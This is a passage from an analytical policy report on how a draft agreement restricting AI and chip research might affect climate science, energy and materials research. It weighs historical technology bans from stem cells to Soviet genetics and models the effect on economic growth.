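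Scientists would therefore still want more detailed physics simulations. Halving the distance between grid points requires four times as many columns of air and twice as many time steps, or eight times the computation. Going from 100 km to 1 km takes a million times (100³) as much computation, or about 20 doublings. If affordable computing doubles every 2.5 years, scientists will be able to run a 1 km simulation for the price of today's 100 km one in about 50 years. If limits on chip research stretched each doubling to five years, it would take about 100 years. Work on emulators the size of ACE2 could probably continue without permission at first, so climate science would lose more from restrictions on chips than from restrictions on AI.

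### Controlling fusion experiments

Fusion engineers try to make hydrogen nuclei join and release energy, which requires temperatures above 100 million degrees. In a tokamak, magnets hold the hot hydrogen gas, called plasma, inside a ring-shaped chamber. A control system must adjust the magnets thousands of times a second to keep the plasma off the walls.

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control fusion plasma by trial and error in a simulator. The network chose voltages for 19 magnetic coils and received a score for how closely the plasma matched a target position, current and shape. It then controlled a real tokamak in Lausanne, where it produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used AI at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds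 ahead and adjust the plasma to avoid it.

These are useful results, but engineers could already control plasmas with conventional software, and both experiments lasted seconds, while a power plant would have to run for months. A controller trained on one machine may also need retraining for another, and engineers would have few chances to learn from mistakes if a failure could damage the reactor.

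AI does not remove the other obstacles to fusion power either. Engineers still need walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment, and they have to produce tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that most reactor designs use as fuel. ITER, the international experiment under construction in France, is not due to begin running on deuterium and tritium until 2039, and it will not generate electricity. The AI systems that control plasma are small and narrow, so a ban would have little direct effect on them. Slower supercomputers could do more harm, since physicists use supercomputers to study plasma turbulence.

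### Predicting new materials

Better batteries and solar cells may depend on materials that nobody has made yet. DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, searches for stable crystals in a loop:

1. Software proposes new crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones.
2. A neural network estimates each crystal's energy, which indicates whether it would break down into other compounds.
3. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising candidates.
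4. The results become training data for the next round.

DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures and considered about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had already made 736 independently. The 380,000 are about eight times the 48,000 identified before, and nearly all of them exist only in a database. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) bases its comparison on the larger total, describing the 2 million as more than 45 times the previous number.

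The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Some of the listed compounds contained rare radioactive elements, and others were small variations on known compounds. GNoME was also not designed to predict whether a crystal conducts ions well or survives a thousand battery charges, which battery companies need to know.

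A related dispute concerned A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that used AI to choose recipes, then mixed and heated the powders automatically. In 2023, its operators reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reanalysed the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which some elements share positions in the crystal. The predictions had treated these compounds as ordered, with each element in its own positions. A-Lab's operators defended the work as proof that a robot could make predicted compounds.

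If the critics are right, better prediction alone won't speed up materials research much, because chemists already have more candidates than they can make and test. A ban would then slow the field only a little at first. It might slow the field more over several decades if later AI would have learned to predict how to make a material and how well it works. Limits on large scientific computers could also slow the quantum-mechanical checks, which chemists need with or without AI.

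### Running the electricity grid

Grid operators have to match supply and demand every second. If they cannot predict wind and sunshine well, they keep gas plants running in reserve. Better weather forecasts reduce this waste, and WeatherNext 3 already predicts wind at turbine height and sunlight for solar farms.

Stern and colleagues cite DeepMind's claim that AI made wind energy about 20% more valuable. In that project, from 2019, a neural network predicted the output of 700 megawatts of American wind farms 36 hours ahead, so that Google could promise deliveries to the grid in advance. DeepMind measured the gain against making no advance promises at all, so a conventional forecast might have achieved much of it.

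AI can also help operators carry more power on existing lines. A line's safe limit depends on its temperature, so it can carry more on a cold, windy day than a fixed limit based on worst-case weather allows. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity without new lines. Much of this gain comes from the sensors, though, which operators can use without advanced AI. Operators are also cautious about letting software act alone, since one rare mistake could cause a blackout.

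These forecasting and control models are mostly small, so a ban that exempted small models would let grid operators keep nearly everything they use now.

### Avoided emissions and data-centre electricity

Two well-known estimates suggest that AI could prevent far more emissions than its data centres cause.

| | International Energy Agency | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Existing AI applications across the energy sector | Power, meat and dairy, and cars |
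| Emissions avoided in 2035 | About 1.4 billion tonnes | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes |
| Data-centre emissions in 2035 | Up to 0.5 billion tonnes | An increase of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes |

The agency's figure is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). It assumes that companies and governments adopt the tools widely. IEA's *AI and climate change* says that nothing yet ensures they will, so the real effect could be marginal. People might also drive more if self-driving cars made driving easier, which could cancel some of the savings.

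Stern and colleagues' higher estimate rests on several generous assumptions. They expect savings of 1.8 billion tonnes from power, 0.9 to 3.0 billion from meat and dairy, and 0.5 to 0.6 billion from cars. Food accounts for nearly all the difference between their low and high totals. The food savings depend on AI helping to make meat and dairy substitutes appealing enough to take 18 to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% otherwise. Without food, the higher total falls to about 2.4 billion tonnes.

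For their power figure, Stern and colleagues assume that AI raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%, which looks too high for most countries. Better forecasts mainly help operators use electricity that they would otherwise waste. If they waste a share c of potential output, using all of it raises output by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − c). At 5% waste, the gain is only 5.3%, and a 20% gain would require nearly 17% waste now. Better maintenance and turbine control could add a little more. Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects and any use of AI to produce more oil and gas.

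Both estimates are mainly about AI roughly as it exists today, so a ban would leave most of these potential savings available and might prevent some growth in data centres.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, less than 2% of the world's total. The IEA projected about 945 TWh for 2030 and attributed nearly half of the growth to servers with AI chips. A ban that stopped that part of the growth would save around 230 TWh a year by 2030, and one that stopped all the growth would save about 460 TWh. RiEnergia puts current data-centre emissions at around 180 million tonnes, or about 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour at 2024 consumption. At that rate, the ban would cut emissions by 100 to 200 million tonnes a year, or 0.3 to 0.5% of energy-related emissions.

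A ban on training might save less than this, because use of existing models could keep growing. The draft agreement's optional cap on chip production would restrain electricity demand more reliably. The agreement's limits on research into efficient chips would raise demand, since data centres would need more power for the same work.

The climate benefit from smaller data centres could also disappear if a ban discouraged companies from using AI to save energy. Losing 7 to 14% of the 1.4 billion tonnes would cancel it. This is plausible because adoption is already slow. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy companies are adopting AI more slowly than data centres' electricity demand is growing. A ban would probably have a small net effect on emissions, and it isn't clear whether they would rise or fall.

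### How much climate policy depends on AI

The most important clean technologies are already cheap. Solar panels cost roughly a tenth of what they did in 2010, and battery prices have fallen almost as far. Even Stern and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about AI, expect it to have a minimal effect on how quickly countries adopt solar and wind, because both are already affordable and attractive.

Renewable energy developers often wait for permits and grid connections. In 2023, at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable projects were waiting to connect to grids worldwide. A new transmission line can take 5 to 15 years to plan, approve and build. Existing language models might help developers prepare applications, but they cannot settle landowners' objections or supply missing electrical transformers.

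Finance is another obstacle, especially in poorer countries. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023. AI could help lenders judge risk by collecting data on earlier projects, as Stern and colleagues suggest. A government guarantee or a lower interest rate would help a solar farm more directly.

AI could matter more for technologies that are not yet ready, such as low-carbon cement, cleaner steel and long-term energy storage. Stern and colleagues say almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 must come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. They cite the International Energy Agency's 2023 roadmap, but in it the agency lowered its estimate to about 35%, from nearly half two years earlier. Companies also have to prove these technologies in large pilot plants, which take years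 to build and often lose money at first.

A country aiming for net zero by 2050 needs most of these technologies on the market by around 2040. The damage from missing AI methods and slower chips would still be fairly small by then, so carbon prices, permits and public money would affect the country's success much more.

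## What past technology bans did to adjacent fields

Governments have restricted many technologies, and some of the restrictions also hurt people doing other work. To measure the harm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the restriction, because a field can shrink for unrelated reasons. They have made serious estimates for three modern cases: American rules on dangerous pathogens, American limits on stem cell funding and Germany's exit from nuclear power. The evidence for the older and more famous cases is mostly anecdotes, some of which are wrong.

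### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law prevented him from owning them. Congress responded by regulating the transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, called select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession. Laboratories had to register, staff needed security checks, and anyone who kept a biological agent without a peaceful purpose could go to prison for up to ten years.

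Congress wanted legitimate research to continue, so any harm to it was collateral. Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for this harm by counting how many papers scientists published per million dollars of research funding. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a comparison. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports their results:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
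|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

Research on *Klebsiella* became more expensive too. If costs for the regulated organisms had followed the same trend, a million dollars would have paid for about 11 anthrax papers and 9 Ebola papers. Beyond that trend, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. These increases are smaller than the fivefold and twofold increases that Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, gave in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*.

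Even the smaller figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research, and that experiments on animals in high-security laboratories are expensive. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse has a stake in the argument because he helped design the original rules and worked for the agency that enforces them, but these objections are reasonable. The government also greatly increased funding after the attacks, and some of the new money probably went to less productive projects.

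The same funding explains why the field grew. Scientists published many more papers on anthrax and Ebola each year, and more institutions took part. New researchers arrived, though many soon left. Grant reports that American laboratories collaborated less with foreign ones on both organisms, but Dias and colleagues found such a decline only for anthrax. That decline was concentrated in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, so the rules may have discouraged some research that they barely covered.

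Interviews and surveys show how the rules slowed researchers down. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant that she waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to train in even a lower-security one. Some of this delay came from the Army's own rules. Her team also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports official estimates that compliance would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

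Some biologists think curators destroyed microbe collections to avoid registering them. Nobody has counted these losses, and Morse notes that some collections might have closed anyway for lack of money. Destroying a collection would do more harm than delaying research, because scientists cannot recreate a strain that no longer exists.

The benefits of the select agent rules are just as hard to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been under the old rules. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that governments should regulate these agents. In a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, researchers complained mainly about the cost of security, the time spent on bureaucracy and inventories, and the barriers to working with foreign scientists. The National Academies warned that the rules might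 impede research that protects people against the diseases these agents cause. A federal advisory board objected in 2009 that strict rules for the less dangerous agents made legitimate research difficult. The following year, President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous agents, and they chose 13 for extra security.

### Embryonic stem cells from 2001 to 2009

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

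*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect through citations. It compared how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off, before and after 2001. Both fields had breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, but the policy applied only to stem cells. If American biology were losing ground to other countries in general, it should have done so in both fields.

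American follow-on research on embryonic stem cells fell by 51% in 2001, relative to research elsewhere and to the trend in RNA interference. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 there was no longer a detectable difference between American output and that of other countries. If expected output had been the same every year, the total shortfall would equal nearly three years of expected American output.

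Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and those with foreign partners lost less to begin with. Interviews suggested that the elite universities had found other sources of money. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, argues that the restriction increased total funding by drawing in money from states, companies and charities. This may be true of later years, but Furman and colleagues say little state money had arrived when the recovery began.

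Limiting one source of money did so much damage partly because laboratories share equipment. A scientist with a federal grant risked breaking the rules by using the same microscope for unapproved cell lines. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes researchers who needed a separate laboratory, with its own staff and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told the magazine that he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources from other projects.

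The study also covers an adjacent field, research on adult and animal stem cells, which kept its federal funding. The American share of this work fell modestly from 2003. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic research with this field instead of with RNA interference, they found a clear American decline in embryonic research only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch between the two fields. But switching should have raised the American share of adult and animal research. The fall in that share suggests either that some of the damage spread, perhaps through laboratories that did both kinds of research, or that other countries were catching up in stem cell research anyway.

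### Psychedelic drugs since 1970

In the 1950s and 1960s, psychiatrists gave LSD to thousands of patients, mostly to treat alcoholism and neurosis. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 put LSD and psilocybin in its strictest category, and a United Nations convention extended similar controls to most of the world a year later. Both allow approved research, but studies in people almost disappeared for two decades. In 1990, the psychiatrist Rick Strassman began giving volunteers DMT, another psychedelic. Research grew quickly after a psilocybin study at Johns Hopkins University in 2006.

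In *The Trials of Psychedelic Therapy* (2018), the historian Matthew Oram argues that psychedelic therapy was already struggling before the drug laws that are often blamed for ending a promising field. From 1962, American law required drug companies to prove through well-controlled studies that their products worked. Psychedelic therapy was hard to test this way because patients could tell whether they had taken the drug and the results depended heavily on the therapist. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s. One group in Maryland nevertheless continued its trials until the mid-1970s.

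No study separates the effect of the law from these other causes. The law most clearly made a revival slow and expensive, since hospitals needed special licences and secure storage for drugs that no company wanted to develop. Young psychiatrists had little reason to specialise in a field with no funding and a bad reputation.

Neighbouring brain research suffered less than research on psychedelics themselves. Pharmacologists continued to study serotonin, the chemical messenger whose receptors psychedelics activate, and the antidepressant Prozac reached American patients in the late 1980s. Many laboratories used DOI, a related compound that stayed outside the strictest American controls for decades, in animal experiments, but researchers had no equally easy substitute for studies in people.

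### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

Germany shut almost half of its nuclear reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed the last three in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from fossil fuel air pollution.

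An earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, and that estimate is still in circulation. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Deaths made up over 70% of the cost, which implies that each was valued at $7.6 million or more. The total therefore depends heavily on how much economists think a government should pay to prevent a death.

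Germany's nuclear phase-out is strong evidence that banning a useful technology can kill people who never used it. It is much weaker evidence that a ban slows adjacent fields, because the harm came from burning coal and not from slower research. German physicists switched on Wendelstein 7-X, one of the world's most advanced fusion experiments, in 2015. Renewable sources grew from about 17% of the country's electricity in 2010 to more than half in 2023.

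Other countries have started to reverse such policies. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, and the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new reactors that August. But repealing a law does not bring back the people who know how to build reactors. The United States never banned nuclear power, but it started almost no new reactors for about three decades. Two reactors it later built at Vogtle in Georgia opened seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the builders and suppliers were inexperienced.

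Supersonic flight is a similar case, though the harm from the ban is less certain. In 1973, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because sonic booms disturbed people and broke windows. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban and introduce a noise standard.

Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before the 1973 overland ban that some accounts blame for ending American supersonic airliners. Concorde flew to New York over the Atlantic from 1977 until 2003, and its fuel consumption would have made it expensive even without the ban. Air forces kept developing supersonic aircraft, so engineers did not lose the underlying science. There is no good estimate of any wider loss to aviation.

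The US ban on supersonic flight over land may have slowed work on quieter aircraft. It restricted speed, which is easy to measure, although the problem was noise. Companies had little reason to design a supersonic plane with a softer boom because they couldn't have flown it at supersonic speed over the United States. In 2016, the policy researchers Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond proposed a noise limit instead for this reason. Limits on AI training have the same weakness because they restrict computation as a proxy for danger.

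### Guns in Japan and ships in China

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868) is the best-known example of a society that gave up a technology. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin describes how the Japanese adopted firearms from Portuguese traders in 1543, made huge numbers of them within decades and then returned to the sword. He attributes the return partly to samurai culture and partly to the shoguns, who brought gunmaking under central control and reduced orders. Perrin wanted to show that people can choose to abandon a weapon without giving up progress elsewhere.

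Historians have objected to most of this story. The shoguns never banned guns outright, and regional lords kept them in their armouries. In 1687 the government ordered a survey of guns in villages but let many farmers keep theirs to scare boars and deer away from crops. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has documented how common these guns were. The simplest explanation for the fall in gun orders is the more than two centuries of peace in the country.

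Japanese gun design stagnated. When American warships arrived in 1853, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which fire when a burning cord touches the powder. European armies had replaced theirs about 150 years earlier. But there is little sign that this stagnation harmed other crafts. Kunitomo Ikkansai, from a famous family of gunsmiths, built reflecting telescopes in the 1830s and used one to record sunspots. His career suggests that skilled people can move into new work if the authorities allow it.

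People also often cite China's restrictions on seafaring as a warning. The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, more than thirty years before Admiral Zheng He set out with the enormous fleets that sailed as far as Africa. Those fleets were a state project, and later emperors stopped paying for them because they were expensive and the Mongols threatened the northern border. People who cite the restrictions usually get the order of events wrong, saying that the Ming emperors sent out the fleets first, then banned ocean-going ships in the 1430s and left the seas to Europeans.

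Ming China's ban on private sea trade lasted nearly two centuries, with long periods of weak enforcement. Merchants smuggled goods despite the ban, and many turned to piracy when officials tried to enforce it strictly in the mid-1500s. The government legalised much of the trade in 1567, and Chinese merchants soon had a large share of commerce in Southeast Asia. Shipbuilders lost the ability to make Zheng He's largest ships, which had few buyers once the state stopped ordering them. It is unclear whether the restrictions held back Chinese science or industry, because there is no similar country without them to compare with China.

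### Soviet genetics

Genetics in the Soviet Union is a much clearer case of damage that spread. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, claimed that plants could pass on traits they acquired from their environment. With Stalin's support, he had the standard theory of genes declared a bourgeois falsehood in August 1948. Universities dropped genetics courses, laboratories destroyed their stocks of fruit flies, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs. Persecution had begun earlier. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, died in prison in 1943. Lysenko lost power only after Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964.

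The Soviet ban on genetics affected anyone whose work depended on it. Doctors learned little about inherited disease. Plant breeders delayed the use of hybrid maize, which had greatly increased American harvests, because its methods relied on genetics. Soviet biologists were also poorly prepared for molecular biology, which grew quickly after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953.

Soviet physics is a rough comparison because it was under the same government. Soviet physicists won three Nobel Prizes between 1958 and 1964, while no Soviet scientist won the prize for medicine. Prizes are a crude measure, and physics had more money because the state wanted nuclear weapons. But the contrast suggests that dictatorship alone did not cause biology's decline.

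The famine of 1932–33 killed millions before Lysenko had much influence, so the popular story is wrong to blame him for it. Some genetics research also survived, contrary to that story. Physicists protected some geneticists by employing them to study radiation, and research resumed at an institute in Novosibirsk in 1957, while Lysenko was still in favour. The recovery still took many years because a generation of biologists had never learned genetics.

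### Nuclear tests and recombinant DNA

Some bans have done little harm to other fields, and the ban on nuclear testing helped computing and fusion research. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and underwater. The United States also stopped underground tests in 1992. Its weapons scientists then had to check without test explosions that ageing bombs would still work, so the government funded a research programme that included much better computer simulations. The programme paid for ASCI Red, which in 1996 became the first computer to perform a trillion operations a second, and for several of its record-breaking successors. It also supported the National Ignition Facility in California, where in 2022 a fusion reaction first released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

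Supercomputers would have improved without a ban on nuclear testing, and the money spent on simulating weapons might have done more good in civilian science. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also helped to end Project Orion, an American plan to propel spacecraft with nuclear explosions. Still, a testing ban that left all neighbouring methods legal encouraged scientists to develop one of them, computer simulation. An AI ban would make this much harder because it would restrict the computers needed for simulation, which many scientists rely on when they cannot experiment.

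In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. The pause ended in February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

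The pause was too short to do much damage, but the guidelines influenced who made the first discoveries. In 1978, groups at Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco, and Genentech, a new company, were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard team, led by Walter Gilbert, wanted to use a natural human gene, which required the strictest containment, so they flew to a military laboratory in England, where the experiment failed because of contamination. Scientists working with Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which let them avoid the strictest rules, and they won the race. American regulators approved their insulin in 1982. The rules harmed Gilbert's team, but patients lost little because another method was available.

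### What made the damage spread

The table compares the eight modern cases on five features that could help to predict damage to neighbouring work.

| Restriction | Shared tools | Boundary | Penalty for scientists | Wait for permission | Loss of trained people | Damage to neighbouring or permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Some | Clear list, but broad | Prison | Months | Higher turnover | Moderate |
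| Stem cells | Many | Clear cut-off date | Loss of funding | Short | Temporary | Probably small |
| Psychedelics | Few | Clear list | Prison | Months or more | Severe | Large in human studies |
| German nuclear power | Few | Clear | None | None | Some | Probably small |
| Supersonic flight | Many, but military use legal | Clear speed limit | Fines | Rarely relevant | Some | Unknown, probably small |
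| Soviet genetics | Many | Vague | Dismissal or prison | No legal route | Severe | Very large |
| Nuclear tests | Few | Clear | None for most | None | Some | Small or positive |
| Recombinant DNA | Many | Fairly clear | Loss of funding | Months at first | Very little | Small |

Eight cases are too few for statistical analysis, and many of the ratings are judgements. New funding and access to foreign laboratories may matter as much as the features in the table. The funding offset some of the damage in the pathogen and nuclear weapons cases, and the access helped stem cell researchers.

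Losing trained people seems to be the most reliable sign of lasting harm. Most stem cell scientists discouraged by George W. Bush's policy stayed in biology and could return to the field within a few years. Soviet geneticists could not return that soon, and psychedelic research restarted with people who had never run a trial. Skills disappear more slowly than funding, so a ban can appear to do little harm for the first decade and then become difficult to reverse.

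Restrictions can burden permitted research that shares equipment with restricted research, even when the boundary between them is clear. Scientists knew which cell lines qualified for federal money, but they still had to duplicate equipment to keep eligible and ineligible work apart. Well-funded laboratories could afford this, which helps explain why elite universities recovered first. Under the draft AI agreement, a wealthy institute could also build separate facilities for approved and restricted work more easily than a small university.

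When a restriction is vague, cautious people avoid work that it allows. A 2024 US policy on dangerous pathogen research was so ambiguous that many of the officials who had to apply it were unsure what it covered. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025. The draft agreement restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", a test that is at least as ambiguous.

The threat of prison makes this caution stronger. Morse reports that many researchers worried that accidentally violating the pathogen rules would damage their careers. *Bacillus anthracis, "la maladie du charbon", Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* counts France's pathogen rules, which also carry judicial sanctions, among the strictest in the world. Clear rules can limit the effect of severe penalties, since a biologist can check whether a bacterium is on a list. Soviet geneticists lacked this protection because officials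 could decide after an experiment that its philosophy was wrong.

Delays do the most harm to people on short contracts. If clearance takes six to nine months instead of one, a researcher with a three-year contract loses another 14 to 22% of that time. A permanent professor can work on something else while waiting, but a young scientist may choose another subject. Long delays can therefore reduce the supply of trained people even if regulators eventually approve every application.

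By these measures, the draft agreement's limits on chip research look dangerous for other fields, because those fields share factories with the restricted research, the boundary between them is vague, and researchers would have to wait for rulings. Work on small weather models seems much less at risk, since forecasters would at first rarely need permission. An exemption office could lower the risk for projects between these extremes if it worked quickly.

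### How far these cases apply to AI

People remember the bans that went badly. Many articles about politics and science mention Lysenko and the Soviet ban on genetics, but few people discuss the 1995 treaty that banned blinding laser weapons, because surgeons and telephone companies kept using lasers. Most countries that prohibit human reproductive cloning have likewise continued other research on cells. A list of famous cases therefore exaggerates how often bans harm adjacent fields. It can also understate the harm, because nobody can name the discoveries that a little-noticed regulation prevented.

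None of these bans covered a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use and that keeps improving. Many more people need computers for their work than need anthrax or supersonic airliners, so the same percentage loss in the restricted field could hurt far more people. A ban on better electric motors in 1900 would be a closer comparison, but no government has ever tried anything like it.

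Most of the modern restrictions also left researchers able to continue their work elsewhere. American stem cell scientists worked with foreign colleagues, and research abroad kept growing until 2004. Under a worldwide ban, a chip engineer could not move to a country that allowed the prohibited work, and private funding would not make it legal. The measured cases could therefore understate the damage from an AI ban that governments enforced everywhere. If many countries refused to join, more of the research would survive, but more of the danger that the ban was meant to prevent would remain too.

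A worldwide ban would also remove the best way to measure the harm it does. Furman and colleagues could detect the American decline only because other countries had different rules. If every country restricted chip research at once, economists could compare the results with old forecasts, but they would struggle to tell whether progress had slowed because of the ban or because chips were approaching physical limits. Governments might then keep a very harmful ban for decades without knowing how much it had slowed research.

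Evidence about long-term effects is especially poor. The stem cell study covers seven years after the policy began, and the pathogen study covers fewer than ten. Only Tokugawa Japan and Ming China kept restrictions for anything close to the centuries a permanent AI ban would last, and historians still disagree about how strictly either government enforced them.

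## From slower research to slower economic growth

Economists can estimate how much a slowdown in research would lower living standards, which counts of lost papers or delayed drugs do not show. They use growth models in which living standards rise because researchers find better ways of making things. In these models, a ban that takes away a research tool makes each researcher less productive.

### A growth model

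Let A be the level of technology, with today's level set at 1. In the standard form, technology grows each year at the rate:

g = c × A^(−b)

Here c rises with research effort, which depends on how many researchers there are and how much their tools help them. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, the same researchers produce the same percentage improvement every year. If b is 3, each time technology, A, doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 2^3 = 8 times as much research. In the simplest version of the model, income per person rises in proportion to A.

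If research effort never changes, c stays fixed and the equation has an exact solution:

A(t) = (1 + b × c × t)^(1/b)

Suppose technology initially grows at 1% a year and b is 3. After 100 years, A is (1 + 3)^(1/3) = 1.59. People are then 59% richer than today, but growth has slowed to 0.25% a year because the same number of researchers face much harder problems.

If a ban also cuts research productivity by 20% from its first year, c falls from 0.01 to 0.008. After a century, A is (1 + 2.4)^(1/3) = 1.50, about 5% lower than without the cut. For a world economy of today's size, that is a loss of more than $5 trillion a year. But stalled research effort costs far more, as the table shows.

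| Case (b = 3) | Technology after 100 years | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort grows 3% a year | 2.72 | 1.00% |
| The same, with research productivity 20% lower | 2.53 | 0.99% |
| Research effort stays constant | 1.59 | 0.25% |
| The same, with research productivity 20% lower | 1.50 | 0.24% |
| The same, with research productivity 50% lower | 1.36 | 0.20% |

When research effort stops growing, the level of technology at the end of the century is 42% lower than it would have been. The ban's collateral damage lowers it by another 5%, or by about 15% if the ban halves research productivity.

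The loss is this small because a 20% cut works like a delay. Researchers need 125 years to do what would have taken them 100, so after a century the world under the ban has the technology that the world without it had in year 80. By then, progress is so slow in both worlds that another 20 years add little. In this model, a single 20% cut never lowers technology by more than about 7%, however long the ban lasts.

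### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The case for a high b comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the measured rate of improvement in things such as chips and crop yields by the number of researchers working on them. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The study found a similar pattern in other fields, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the study. American crop yields rose by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Research effort across the whole economy has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

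Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study, later used its results to set b at about 3 in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022). If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, b is closer to 2. The 20% cut would then leave technology 7% lower after a century instead of 5%.

Individual fields can have a very different b. Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, which multiplied it several million times, while the research needed for each doubling rose only 18-fold. These figures imply a b of about 0.2 for chips. If research effort on chips stayed constant and a ban cut its productivity by 20%, density after 20 years would be about 46% lower than without the cut. The delay would still be only four years, but that is a long time in such a fast-moving field. Physical limits may have raised b for chips since 2014, which would shrink the loss. Even so, an average for the whole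 economy can hide severe damage to the industry the draft agreement restricts most directly.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual reading of the evidence in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, though the data are too noisy to rule out no change. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, per research dollar. This makes it harder to argue that companies are merely patenting more trivial inventions.

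If ideas are as easy to find as ever, something else must be slowing growth. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets that reward innovation less than they used to. Less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones, and a new patent now raises its owner's share price less than it once did. Nobody has a good explanation for either change, but possible causes include powerful incumbents, regulation and poor investment decisions.

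Fort and colleagues find that a firm's patents are still correlated with productivity growth about as strongly as they were four decades ago. If they are right, ideas remain valuable and b may be close to 0, which would make losing a research tool more damaging. With b at 0 and growth starting at 1% a year, a 20% cut in research productivity permanently lowers growth to 0.8% a year. After a century, technology is 2.23 times today's level instead of 2.72, or 18% lower, and the gap keeps widening.

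Governments could, however, make up some of the loss without new research tools by making it easier for good firms to displace bad ones. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that a large population of genius-level AIs is what the economy needs to grow if Bloom and colleagues are right, but that more researchers may not be enough if markets are the real constraint.

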